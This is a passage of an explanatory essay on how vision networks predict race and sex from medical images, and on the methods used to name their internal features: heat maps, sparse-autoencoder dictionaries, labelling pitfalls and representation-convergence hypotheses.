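
Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained convolutional networks to predict whether patients identified as Asian, Black or White. They used about 680,000 chest X-rays from three American collections: MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and a private one from Emory University. They treat race as a social, political and legal category, and note that there is more genetic variation within races than between them.

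They measured success by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. Suppose you randomly pick one X-ray of a Black patient and one of a patient who isn't Black. The AUC is the chance that the network gives the Black patient's X-ray the higher score for "Black". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The networks reached an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 on new patients from the collection used in training, and 0.91 to 0.98 on patients from one of the other collections. The method also worked on other body parts, with an AUC of 0.96 for chest CT scans (0.87 and 0.90 on scans from other sources), 0.91 for neck X-rays and 0.81 for mammograms.

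There is less evidence about what doctors can do. Gichoya and colleagues describe a "widely held, but tacit, belief among radiologists" that recognising race from such images is almost impossible, but they report no test of it in their main text. Radiologists also never train, as the networks did, on hundreds of thousands of images with the correct answers.

### The search for the cue

Gichoya and colleagues first checked whether the networks were using body size. A statistical model given only each patient's body-mass index reached an AUC of 0.55. The image networks still reached 0.92 to 0.99 among patients of similar body-mass index, so this index can't be the main cue. Body shape could still matter, because body-mass index is a poor measure of where a person carries fat or muscle. For mammograms, breast density and age together gave an AUC of 0.61, well below the network's 0.81.

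Disease was another possible explanation, because some illnesses are more common in some groups. But models that received only the diagnoses reached at most 0.61, and the networks did about as well on X-rays without any recorded disease as on the whole collection. However, a network trained on images with the same mix of diseases in each group reached only 0.75. The main text doesn't discuss this drop. The cause may have been less training data, since balancing a collection usually means discarding images.

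Earlier studies had found higher average bone density in Black patients, and dense bone looks bright on an X-ray. Gichoya and colleagues therefore capped every pixel at 60% of full brightness and trained new networks on the resulting images. The AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95. This makes bone brightness an unlikely explanation, but the cap leaves the shapes of the bones visible, and they could not check how much bone remained in the images.

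They also looked for a particular region. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, the preprint of the same study, divided each X-ray into a grid of nine patches. Networks trained with any one patch blacked out reached 0.90 or 0.91 at telling White patients from the others. The researchers then trained networks on a single patch, with these results:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
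|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Centre | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The small metal marker that technicians put in one corner to label an X-ray can't produce this pattern. The patches also don't seem to hold separate pieces of the evidence. If each held an equal, independent share, and the scores followed bell curves, a network that reached 0.91 with the whole image would reach only about 0.67 with one patch. Most patches did much better, so they must contain much of the same information. That information could come from something that affects most of the picture, such as its contrast, or from a bodily difference visible in many places.

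Finally, the researchers removed either fine or coarse detail from the images. Networks did well without fine detail until the images were very blurred, and networks trained on images of only four by four pixels still did somewhat better than chance. Networks also did well without coarse detail, even on images that the radiologists in the team could no longer recognise as X-rays. The information is therefore not only in fine texture or only in large shapes.

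None of these tests identified the cue, partly because of their design. In most of them, the researchers altered the images and then trained a new network on them. If the new network scores high, the remaining information is enough to predict race, but the original network may have used the part they removed. If several cues are each sufficient, removing them one at a time makes each look unimportant.

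### Body, machine or hospital practice

Because the networks also succeeded on other collections, a quirk of one hospital can't explain their results, but a practice shared by many hospitals might. Bavli and Jones, in a history of race adjustment in X-ray imaging, describe how American technicians in the 1960s routinely gave Black patients higher doses of radiation, following manufacturers' guidelines. A network trained on images from one hospital of that period might have used the effects of the dose to predict race at another.

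Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether models could identify race from an X-ray's shades of grey alone. For each of 298,827 X-rays, they counted how many pixels had each shade. Shuffling the pixels would not change these counts, so they contain no information about shapes. The best model reached an AUC of 0.77 at distinguishing Black patients from everyone else. The shades of grey therefore carry some information about race, but they depend on both the patient's build and the X-ray machine.

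Burns and colleagues also trained networks on complete images from a single scanner model. The AUC was 0.99, and it remained 0.99 when they fixed the voltage and kept the exposure within a narrow range. Differences in these settings therefore can't be necessary for the prediction.

The direction of the beam may matter more. Technicians usually take chest X-rays from back to front, but often from front to back when a patient can't stand. If one racial group has more X-rays taken in one direction, the direction gives a network evidence about race. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite a 2024 article by Lotter for the finding that recording conditions such as the direction are major contributors to the effect. They don't say how much of it the direction explains.

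Their own experiment tested whether simple changes to the images would hide race. They trained a network to detect diseases, then trained a probe to predict race from the network's internal activity. On X-rays from another hospital, the probe's AUC was 0.62. Cropping the images to a box around the lungs lowered it to 0.59 and hardly affected diagnosis. Blacking out everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them lowered it to 0.57, but the AUC for diagnosis also fell, from 0.74 to 0.70. At the hospital that supplied the training images, neither change made a clear difference.

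Banerjee and colleagues had obtained 0.80 to 0.86 with a similar procedure. Sutariya and Petersen used only frontal X-rays, one per patient, and a test set with equal numbers from each group for each disease. Some of these precautions may have removed cues to race, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos, even those from another institution. Predictions of race were less accurate and didn't carry over well to another institution. They seemed to depend on other characteristics that differed between racial groups in a particular set of patients.

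For X-rays, the most likely explanation is a mixture of recording conditions and cues in the body. Recording conditions contribute to the effect, but the scanner model and its main settings don't account for it. None of these experiments rules out a cue in the body or shows how much each source contributes.

### Sex from the retina

A bodily cue is more plausible for sex, since men's and women's bodies differ in many ways. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.97 for predicting sex from retinal photographs, which surprised many eye doctors. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, noted that nobody had yet replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, came close with an AUC of 0.93. According to the review *Comparing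 code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, their network's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere.

Yamashita and colleagues looked for differences between men's and women's retinas that people could learn to see. They built a statistical model to predict sex from features that eye doctors already measure, such as the paths of blood vessels and the shape of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports an AUC of 0.78 for the model in young adults. Women's retinas showed more green and blue and had a more oval disc, and one of the main arteries ran closer to the fovea.

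The researchers didn't derive these named cues from a network, so the network may not use them. The gap between 0.78 and 0.93 suggests that networks use other cues as well, or measure the same ones more precisely, although the two figures come from different groups of people.

The 0.78 is the score of a model that received exact measurements, while a person would have to judge by eye how oval a disc is. To find out whether people can learn this, experimenters would have to test them on new photographs before and after teaching them the cues. They would also need a second group that practised with the correct answers but wasn't taught the cues, since practice alone might improve the scores.

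### What a heat map can show

Researchers often try to explain a network's answer with a heat map of the picture. Gichoya and colleagues used a common method called Grad-CAM. It combines the maps of activity from a late layer of the network:

heat(u) = max(0, w₁A₁(u) + w₂A₂(u) + …)

A₁(u) is the activity of the first map at position u, and w₁ is how much the score for the answer changes, on average, as that map's activity increases. Suppose two maps have activities of 4 and 2 at the centre of a retina, and weights of 0.5 and −0.5. The heat there is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. It would be the same whether the first map responded to a colour, the angle of a vessel or the texture of the surface, because the formula doesn't include what a map detects.

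In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, heat maps for women's eyes mostly highlighted the macula, the central area of the retina, while those for men's eyes highlighted the optic disc and the outer blood vessels. An eye doctor still wouldn't know from these maps what to look for in the macula. The maps covered only pictures that the network classified correctly, so they can't show whether it used the wrong part of the image when it made mistakes.

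For race, the heat maps didn't consistently highlight any region. When Gichoya and colleagues covered the highlighted areas and tested the original network again, its AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or higher. The highlighted areas therefore contributed to the network's predictions, but it could also use evidence from elsewhere.

A high AUC shows that the network predicts race from information in the images. A heat map shows at most where some of that information lies, but neither shows what the information is.

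### Auditing a cue without a name

The evidence is weaker still for a network that diagnoses disease, because a probe can find information about race that the network doesn't use in its diagnoses. Sutariya and Petersen cite work by Glocker and colleagues, who found about as much information about race in a diagnostic network as in one trained on ordinary photographs, so learning to diagnose had apparently added little. But Inside Precision Medicine reports on a study in which the networks best at predicting demographic information were also the worst at diagnosing some groups. That is a correlation, and differences between the groups' images could cause both.

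An auditor can count a network's errors in each group without knowing what the network uses. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) did this for 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals. Within each hospital, no model ranked sick patients above healthy ones significantly better in one racial group than in another. But when all groups had the same threshold for a positive result, the false alarm rate differed significantly between racial groups in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median difference was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease at the first hospital, and six at the second.

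Both results can be true at once. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and one group's scores are all 0.1 higher than another's. The order within each group is the same, but a healthy patient who would score 0.45 in one group scores 0.55 in the other and gets a false alarm. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold for each group before retraining the model. They found the same pattern using an image encoder with random weights, so the pattern can appear even if a network hasn't learned anything about race.

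This kind of audit finds unequal errors without identifying the cue, but it requires records of each patient's race and covers only the groups that someone thought to compare. It also can't predict how a network will perform at a new hospital. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 or pneumonia but had partly learned to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from.

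Suppose a collection contains 1,000 patients from each of two hospitals, and 30% of patients at one have pneumonia but only 5% at the other. A network that recognised only the hospital would reach an AUC of 0.72 on the whole collection but do no better than guessing within either hospital.

When nobody can name the cue a network uses, engineers can't cover it to see whether the diagnoses change. They also can't check whether the next hospital's images contain it, as they could with a metal marker in the corner. The hospital therefore has to test the network on its own patients, and test it again whenever it changes its scanners or procedures. Radiologists who check the results are a weak safeguard. Banerjee and colleagues point out that if a network used race to misdiagnose every Black patient, radiologists looking at the same X-rays couldn't tell.

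## Naming the features inside a vision model

Engineers who can't find a network's cue by altering its pictures can look for it inside the network. They choose one unit, see which pictures activate it, and give it a label such as "curve" or "dog". In a convolutional network, a unit is usually one of the maps the kernels produce. In a transformer, it can be one position in each patch's list of numbers. With reliable labels, a hospital could check whether a network that diagnoses pneumonia has a unit for the metal marker in the corner of an X-ray. But a label is a person's description of a network's feature, so it can be wrong wherever people and networks divide pictures differently.

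### Finding out what a unit responds to

Researchers usually combine four steps:

1. They run the network on a large collection of pictures and collect those that activate the unit most.
2. They synthesise a picture that activates the unit strongly, using the same kind of search as for metamers. Researchers call this feature visualisation.
3. They write a label that fits both kinds of picture.
4. They test the label on new pictures that vary the supposed feature and little else.

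No single step is enough to name a unit. Photographs contain many things besides the one that activates it. *Curve Detectors*, an article about GoogLeNet, describes a unit that responds to curves, though its most activating photographs often showed clocks and could have led to the label "clock". The synthesised pictures showed curves, and simple drawings of curves raised the unit's activity to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. Synthesised pictures, like metamers, can look like noise to people, so programs shift and rotate the picture during the search to favour patterns that survive such changes.

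Sometimes the pictures share a property that has no everyday name. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), from the same series, describes 15 units in GoogLeNet that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth or blurred area on the other. One responded to a hummingbird's head feathers against a blurred background and to the mesh of a microphone. The label "edge of an object" would fit many of these photographs but not all, because the unit also responded to changes in detail where no object ended.

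The researchers tested their description with artificial patterns that had fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, varying the angle of the border and the difference in coarseness. Each unit responded most strongly to a limited range of angles, and together the units covered the full circle. The network's weights independently supported the description, since each unit received positive input from fine-texture units on one side and negative input from them on the other, with the reverse for coarse-texture units. In the next layer, eight of the 20 units most strongly connected to these detectors helped to find boundaries. AlexNet and two other networks had similar units about a third of the way through.

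Animals may have a visual feature even if people have no word for it. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) found something similar in mice in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They recorded neurons while mice saw 5,100 photographs, then trained a network to predict each neuron's response. They used the network to synthesise 20 pictures per neuron that differed from one another as much as possible, but were each predicted to produce at least 85% of the neuron's strongest response. When they showed these pictures to the mice, 500 neurons averaged 75% of their strongest response.

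Many of the mouse neurons responded to any piece of a certain fine texture in one part of their receptive field and to one fixed, coarser pattern in the other part. The units in GoogLeNet respond to a wider range of coarse patterns, and the neurons were from mice, not people. Still, the resemblance makes it less likely that this feature occurs only in artificial networks.

### From single units to a dictionary

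Many units have no good label because they respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and car bonnets. *Zoom In*, another article in the series, therefore defines a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of units. A network with 768 units can have far more than 768 directions, as long as only a few matter for any one picture.

A sparse autoencoder is an algorithm that searches for these directions. It turns the network's activity into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activity from that list. Each feature in the resulting dictionary has a fixed direction of length 1. In the standard version, training minimises

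loss = ‖a − a′‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

where a is the network's activity, a′ is the rebuilt activity, and each z is the strength of one feature, which can't be negative. The part before the plus sign measures the error in rebuilding. The part after it is a penalty on activity, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. Without the penalty, the algorithm could use hundreds of features for every picture, and none of them would need to mean anything.

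The size of the dictionary affects which features the algorithm finds. Suppose a network has two units, and a patch from a red car produces the activity (2, 1). A dictionary with room for two features might have "car" in the direction (1, 0) and "red" in the direction (0, 1). It rebuilds the patch exactly with strengths of 2 and 1, so if λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.1 × (2 + 1), or 0.30. A larger dictionary could add "red car" in the direction (0.89, 0.45). That feature alone rebuilds the patch with a strength of 2.24, which lowers the loss to 0.22.

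The algorithm therefore favors adding a "red car" feature as soon as there is room for one, even though the network's activity hasn't changed. With even more room, it might split "car" into wheels, windscreens and sports cars. So a researcher who finds a separate feature for red cars can't conclude that the network treats them as a separate kind of thing.

### A dictionary for DINOv2

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a dictionary of 32,000 features for DINOv2, a model that did well on the visual anagrams. The researchers built it using about 1.4 million ImageNet photographs, and capped the number of active features at about eight per patch instead of using a penalty. Ordinary sparse autoencoders can find different features each time they are trained, so the researchers also required every feature's direction to be a weighted average of activity that real pictures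 produce. The dictionary accounted for more than 88% of the variation in DINOv2's activity, so labels for its features leave up to 12% undescribed.

They then looked at three tasks: naming the object, segmentation and estimating depth. For each task, a simple last stage multiplies DINOv2's activity by a set of weights, so the contribution of each feature is easy to calculate:

contribution = average strength × weight for the answer

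Naming used a much wider range of features than the other tasks, probably because it has 1,000 possible answers. For segmentation, the 50 most important features were all active along the borders of objects, such as the edge of a tower or the outline of an animal's ear. To study depth, Fel and colleagues removed shadows, fine detail or other cues from the photographs and checked which features became less active. Most of the important depth features fell into three groups, which responded to converging lines, to shadows and soft changes in light, or to abrupt changes between detailed and smooth areas. People also use perspective and shading to judge depth, and DINOv2 learned these features without any information about distance.

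For several categories, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important features for naming the object was active across much of the picture but not on the animal. It disappeared when the researchers covered the animal, so it depended on the animal being there. Attention allows the numbers for a patch of grass to contain evidence of a rabbit elsewhere in the picture. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" features and interpret them as "the object exists, but not here". A heat map of such a feature would highlight the grass and wrongly suggest that DINOv2 recognises rabbits by their surroundings.

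The cap on active features may have contributed to this pattern. On the rabbit, features for ears, eyes and fur may take up the eight or so available places, leaving none for a general feature for "this picture contains a rabbit". The gap over the rabbit would then come from the dictionary, and DINOv2 might not represent "not here" at all. Researchers could test this by training a second dictionary on the same activity with a looser cap.

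Hundreds of other features were active only on DINOv2's registers, which are extra lists of numbers that don't belong to any patch. These features responded to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur, lens effects and artistic style. Three other features were active throughout the collection and marked whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom. A person looking for objects and parts would have no reason to expect these position features.

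Some pairs of features pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, such as one for white shirts and one for black shirts. The network may represent each pair as the two ends of one scale. The dictionary has to use a separate feature for each end because feature strengths can't be negative.

Fel and colleagues doubt that directions are the right description. They propose that the activity for a patch is a sum of several mixtures, which might place the patch near "rabbit" among animals, near "brown" among colours and near "fluffy" among textures. Each concept would then be a region around a typical example. Moving from "fox" towards "rabbit" would make a patch more rabbit-like up to a point, but moving further would lead to activity that no picture produces. Attention computes weighted averages, which fits this proposal, but the other evidence is indirect. For instance, the dictionary's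 features were more alike than random directions would be, whereas the usual theory predicts features that are as different as possible.

### When a label fits only the strongest images

Suppose a researcher labels a feature "dog" because the 20 pictures that activate it most all show dogs. The whole collection has 10,000 pictures, 500 of them with dogs. The feature is active on 1,000 pictures, but only 200 of these show a dog. Two measures describe how well the label fits:

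precision = active pictures that fit the label / all active pictures = 200 / 1,000 = 20%

recall = active pictures that fit the label / all pictures that fit the label = 200 / 500 = 40%

Weak activity might matter less, so the researcher could also weight each picture by how active the feature is. If the average activity is 10 for the top 20 pictures and 2 for the other 980, the total is 200 + 1,960, or 2,160. The dog pictures contribute 20 × 10 + 180 × 2, or 560, which is 26% of the total. About three quarters of the feature's activity therefore occurs on pictures without dogs.

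The other pictures might show cats, teddy bears and shaggy rugs. If 900 of the 1,000 active pictures contain fur, and 1,200 pictures in the collection do, the label "fur" has a precision of 90% and a recall of 75%. A researcher could not have learned this from the top 20 pictures, because they fit both labels. More than 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are dog breeds, so a researcher who searches ImageNet for the pictures that most activate a fur feature may well find dogs.

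The scores also depend on the threshold above which the feature counts as active. If the researcher counts it as active only on the 20 pictures that activate it most, the precision of "dog" rises to 100%, but its recall falls to 4%. A precision score is therefore hard to interpret without the recall and the threshold.

For *Curve Detectors*, Nick Cammarata tested one unit's "curve detector" label by hand-sorting more than 800 pictures drawn from all levels of the unit's activity, without seeing how active it was for each one. When the unit was strongly active, the picture almost always contained a curve. Strong activity was rare, however, as the unit was active only 11% of the time, and usually weakly. Clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the unit's total activity.

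The remaining 45% doesn't necessarily count against the label. The researchers displayed the parts of these pictures that had activated the unit, and many contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed. The article doesn't report precision and recall because mistakes like these, among the many weak cases, would have dominated the recall. So a low score can also mean that the network detects the labelled feature better than the person checking it.

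### The same unit in different collections

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much a unit's label can depend on the collection of text searched. They looked for the sentences that most activated units in BERT, a language model. For one unit, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each set suggested a clear label, but no label fitted all three.

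The researchers repeated this with 25 units and four collections. Two people looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained a unit's top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the real sets and 14% of the random ones. Across the four collections, a unit had 2.5 different patterns on average.

They also tried random directions, which there was no reason to expect the network to use. Both people found patterns in 82% of the sets of top examples for these directions. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore no evidence that the network uses that direction as a feature.

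Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the furthest sentences in almost any direction tend to come from one small group and have something in common. The collections of sentences also occupy different regions, so the furthest group differs from one collection to the next. The illusion didn't apply to some units, which became more active with certain words in all four collections.

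They did not test pictures, but vision networks also represent similar pictures as close together, so a feature that looks like "dog" in ImageNet might likewise look like something else in street scenes or X-rays. Researchers can guard against this by repeating the search in several image collections and including random directions for comparison. Mahner and colleagues' "animal" dimension left out many animals, so the problem isn't limited to text.

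### Can people predict what a unit will do?

If people understand a unit, they should be able to predict which new pictures will activate it. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used this test to find out whether larger or newer networks are easier to understand. This seemed plausible because networks trained on more pictures make errors more like people's, and a larger network has room to give each feature its own unit.

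The researchers chose nine networks, from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million adjustable weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had learned from about one million pictures and others from 400 million. The researchers picked 84 units at random from each network, and 30 people judged each unit. Each person saw nine pictures that strongly activated the unit and nine that activated it least, then predicted which of two new photographs would activate it more. To make this as easy as possible, the researchers used photographs from the two extremes of the unit's activity.

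With real photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, compared with 50% for guessing. They did no better with any of the newer networks than with GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old, and slightly worse with the newest designs. Synthesised pictures helped people less than photographs did for every network the researchers tested them on. Networks that were more accurate, or whose answers were more like people's, were no easier to understand.

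The 80% accuracy also depended on using the most extreme photographs. When the researchers tested two networks with photographs from slightly less extreme levels of activity, starting at the 99th percentile, people's accuracy fell sharply, and with synthesised examples it fell almost to chance. Activity was distributed smoothly, with no separate cluster of extreme pictures, so the units probably weren't doing something different at their highest activity. People had learned what a unit's strongest pictures looked like but not how the unit behaved in general, much like the researcher who labelled the fur feature "dog".

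These results are about single units in networks that predate the leading systems of late 2026. Dictionary features might be easier to understand, since the algorithm that finds them looks for directions that leave only a few features active at a time. But Zimmermann and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between how few pictures a unit was active on and how easy it was to understand.

### Labels written by a program

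Testing labels on people is expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that judging GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and about $25,000. At the same rate, the 32,000 features from DINOv2 would need almost a million answers and cost over $110,000. The researchers released their data, which include more than 130,000 answers, so that others could develop automatic tests that agree with human judgements.

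A program can also write the labels. It might show a vision-language model the pictures that activate a feature most and ask what they have in common. Another model can then test the label by using it to predict which new pictures will activate the feature. If the new pictures also include only strong activators, this test repeats the mistake in the "dog" example. A better test would include pictures that activate the feature weakly, pictures that fit the label but don't activate the feature, and pictures from another collection.

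Automatic labels may also favour features that people already have words for. Zimmermann and colleagues mention a method by Kalibhat and colleagues that uses CLIP to find descriptions of units. CLIP learned from captions, and few captions mention that the left side of a picture has finer detail than the right, so the method might label a high-low frequency detector "bird" or "microphone", after the objects in the photographs that activate it most. An "Elsewhere" feature is even harder to label, because a cropped picture of the active area would show only grass.

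If one model writes the labels and a similar model tests them, both may miss the same features. A high score would then show that the two models use words in similar ways, which is a reason to test at least some labels with people.

### Features that respond to motion

For a video model, the usual display of a unit's top images can hide the feature. Suppose a unit responds to anything moving left. Its top clips might show a hand pushing a cup, a car leaving a junction and a dog crossing a lawn. Still frames from these clips would not show the movement, so a researcher might look for a shared object or colour instead and find one by chance. In a video made of moving noise, like those in SpookyBench, a still frame would show only noise. To identify the feature, the researcher has to compare the unit's response to the clip, to the same frames in a different order and to a single frame repeated.

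Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, turned this idea into a measurement. They call information static if a single frame contains it, and dynamic if an observer has to combine several frames. To separate the two, they made two kinds of video pair:

- Static pairs had the same frames in a different random order, which preserves each picture but disrupts the motion.
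- Dynamic pairs had the same motion in two artistic styles, which changes the colours and textures.

For each unit, Kowal and colleagues calculated the correlation between its activity on the two videos in a pair, across many pairs. If the correlation is 0.9 for shuffled videos and 0.2 for restyled ones, the unit depends on the pictures and hardly on their order. They called a unit static if only its correlation for shuffled videos was above 0.5, dynamic if only its correlation for restyled videos was, and joint if both were.

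When trained on Kinetics, most networks that process all frames in a single pathway had mainly static and joint units, whether they were transformers or convolutional networks. Networks with an additional pathway for closely spaced frames had many dynamic units in that pathway.

The training videos mattered too. The table shows scores for the last layer of two networks, one that takes eight widely spaced frames and one that takes 32 closely spaced ones. The Something-Something videos show the same objects moving in different ways, such as left to right or right to left. Diving48 contains dives that differ by as little as one rotation.

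| Training videos | Eight frames: static | Eight frames: dynamic | 32 frames: static | 32 frames: dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics | 38.4 | 21.4 | 30.9 | 27.3 |
| Diving48 | 34.0 | 23.1 | 27.3 | 23.8 |
| Something-Something | 30.7 | 28.2 | 21.9 | 31.6 |

Kowal and colleagues give these scores as percentages of units, but they come from a formula that also includes pairs of identical videos:

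static score = e^S / (e^S + e^D + e¹)

S is the average correlation for shuffled videos, D is the average for restyled ones, and identical videos have a correlation of 1. The scores of 38.4 and 21.4 imply that S is about 0.95 and D is about 0.37. So shuffling the frames barely affected the eight-frame network trained on Kinetics, a much stronger result than "38.4% static" suggests.

Networks trained on Diving48 still encoded more static than dynamic information, although the dataset was supposed to require attention to motion. To check whether it does, Kowal and colleagues trained networks on shuffled frames. Accuracy held up fairly well on Kinetics and Diving48 but fell more on Something-Something. A network apparently learns dynamic features when it can't tell its training videos apart without them, which fits the earlier evidence that training on video isn't enough by itself.

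The dynamic label is more reliable than the joint one. Restyling a video changes a cat's colour and texture but largely preserves its outline, and shuffling the frames preserves the outline in each one. A unit that responds to cat-shaped outlines in single frames would therefore pass both tests and count as joint, although it uses no motion. To separate such units from those that combine appearance and motion, researchers would need pairs that also change the outlines.

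A follow-up, *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (2022), still described the explanation of video models as under-explored. The networks in the original study predate V-JEPA 2 and the other encoders since tested on moving noise. Counting the dynamic units in those encoders would help explain their failures. If they had many such units but still missed the hidden shapes, they would probably be detecting the motion but failing to group it.

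### Changing a feature instead of describing it

Even a label with perfect precision and recall doesn't show that the network uses the feature. Researchers can test this by changing the feature's strength, without changing the picture, and letting the rest of the network compute a new answer. In DINOv2's last layer, the effect is easy to calculate. If an "Elsewhere" feature has a strength of 2 and a weight of 0.5 for "rabbit", setting its strength to zero lowers the score for "rabbit" by 1. If "fox" was less than 1 behind and didn't depend on that feature, the answer changes from "rabbit" to "fox". In earlier layers, the change passes through further computations, so researchers have to run the rest of the network to see the result.

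Covering the rabbit in the photograph shows that the rabbit activates the feature, but not what the feature then does.

Changing a feature doesn't reveal what to call it, either. Removing the fur feature might lower the score for "dog", just as removing a real dog feature would. The researcher would still need pictures of rugs and hairless dogs to tell the two apart. Very large changes can also mislead, because they may produce activity that no picture would, and the network's response to that activity may have little to do with how the network normally works.

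For the chest X-rays, however, an intervention could be useful even if no one had named the features. An engineer could build a dictionary for a network that diagnoses pneumonia, find the features that best predict a patient's race, and set them to zero. If the diagnoses changed, the network must have been using those features, whether they reflect the direction of the X-ray beam or the patient's body. But those features might also carry information about the disease, so the engineer would have to compare the effect with that of removing other features of similar strength. If the diagnoses stayed the same, the network might still be using information about race from other features, just as most patches of an X-ray were enough on their own to predict race.

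## Whether better models come to divide the world as people do

The features inside a network would be much easier to name if better networks divided the world more as people do, because engineers could look for familiar concepts and expect to find them. Whether this happens depends partly on why people divide the world as they do. If their divisions reflect structure in the world, any good learner should discover them, but a better model may have little use for divisions that come from human eyes, bodies and needs.

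### The natural abstraction hypothesis

An abstraction is a summary that leaves out most of a thing's details but keeps what matters for predicting its effects on other things. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but someone who wants to predict what the rest of the machine will do needs only its angle of rotation. If a gear with 20 teeth turns by 90 degrees, a gear with 40 teeth that meshes with it turns by 45, wherever the individual atoms are. In symbols, f(X) is a good summary of a thing X if

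P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

for anything Y far enough away. The left side is the probability of Y given every detail of X, and the right side is its probability given only the summary.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the structure of the world makes some summaries of it more useful than others, so many kinds of learners should arrive at the same ones. It implies that people and neural networks both learn the concept "tree" because it helps them predict what happens around trees, even if brains and networks work differently.

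John Maxwell distinguishes a stronger version, in which all capable learners converge on a single set of concepts, from a weaker one, in which there is a small range of useful concepts and different learners may use different ones. The weaker version is consistent with one person packing a mug by size and another storing it with the drinkware. It is also consistent with the odd-one-out experiments, in which much of the difference between people and a model lay in how heavily each weighted the same features.

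Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of networks, has suggested that very simple models are easy to understand but somewhat stronger ones are harder. In his account, the stronger models lack the capacity for the concepts they need, so they learn confused mixtures, such as a single unit that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The concepts become recognisable as models approach human ability, then unfamiliar again as models surpass it. A preference for texture might belong to the confused stage, or it might come from learning from still images, as the moving-input hypothesis suggests.

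The curve is hard to test because nobody has specified how to measure a model's position on it. A strange feature could mean that the model is too weak or that it is already too strong. Zimmermann and colleagues found no sign that features become easier to understand as models approach human ability, at least for single units, which were no easier to understand in newer networks.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

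*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a related claim that is easier to test. It proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of things, much as networks see only pictures or text.

To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten pictures closest to it in the vision model's representation. For its caption, they found the ten closest captions in the language model's representation. They then calculated

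score = neighbours in common / 10

and averaged the results. If three of the ten captions belong to three of the ten pictures, the score is 0.3. Two unrelated representations would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01.

More capable language models had representations more similar to those of vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another. But even the most similar language and vision models shared only about 16% of their nearest neighbours, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this counts as strong agreement.

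They also explain why convergence might happen. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, and larger networks are more likely to find the best of them. Many training methods also give things similar representations if they often occur together. In an idealised case, the similarity of a and b becomes, apart from a constant,

log [ P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Suppose cats appear in 10% of scenes, sofas in 20% and both in 6%. By chance, both would appear in only 2% of scenes (0.10 × 0.20), so cats and sofas occur together three times as often as expected. If each scene has exactly one description and each description fits only one scene, a learner that sees the scenes and one that reads about them would calculate the same similarity between cats and sofas. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together, in photographs or in text, and both arrangements roughly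 matched the one people perceive.

Most real captions break the one-to-one rule, because "a cat on a sofa" fits many pictures. Huh and colleagues accept that missing information limits how closely two models can agree. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) offers a theorem about when agreement would be exact. The two kinds of data have to show the same world, and the training pairs have to relate the same states of that world. The paper also describes a text encoder with 109 million weights that matches vision models better than language models 660 times its size do, so a suitable training goal can improve agreement more than greater size does.

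### How much the models share

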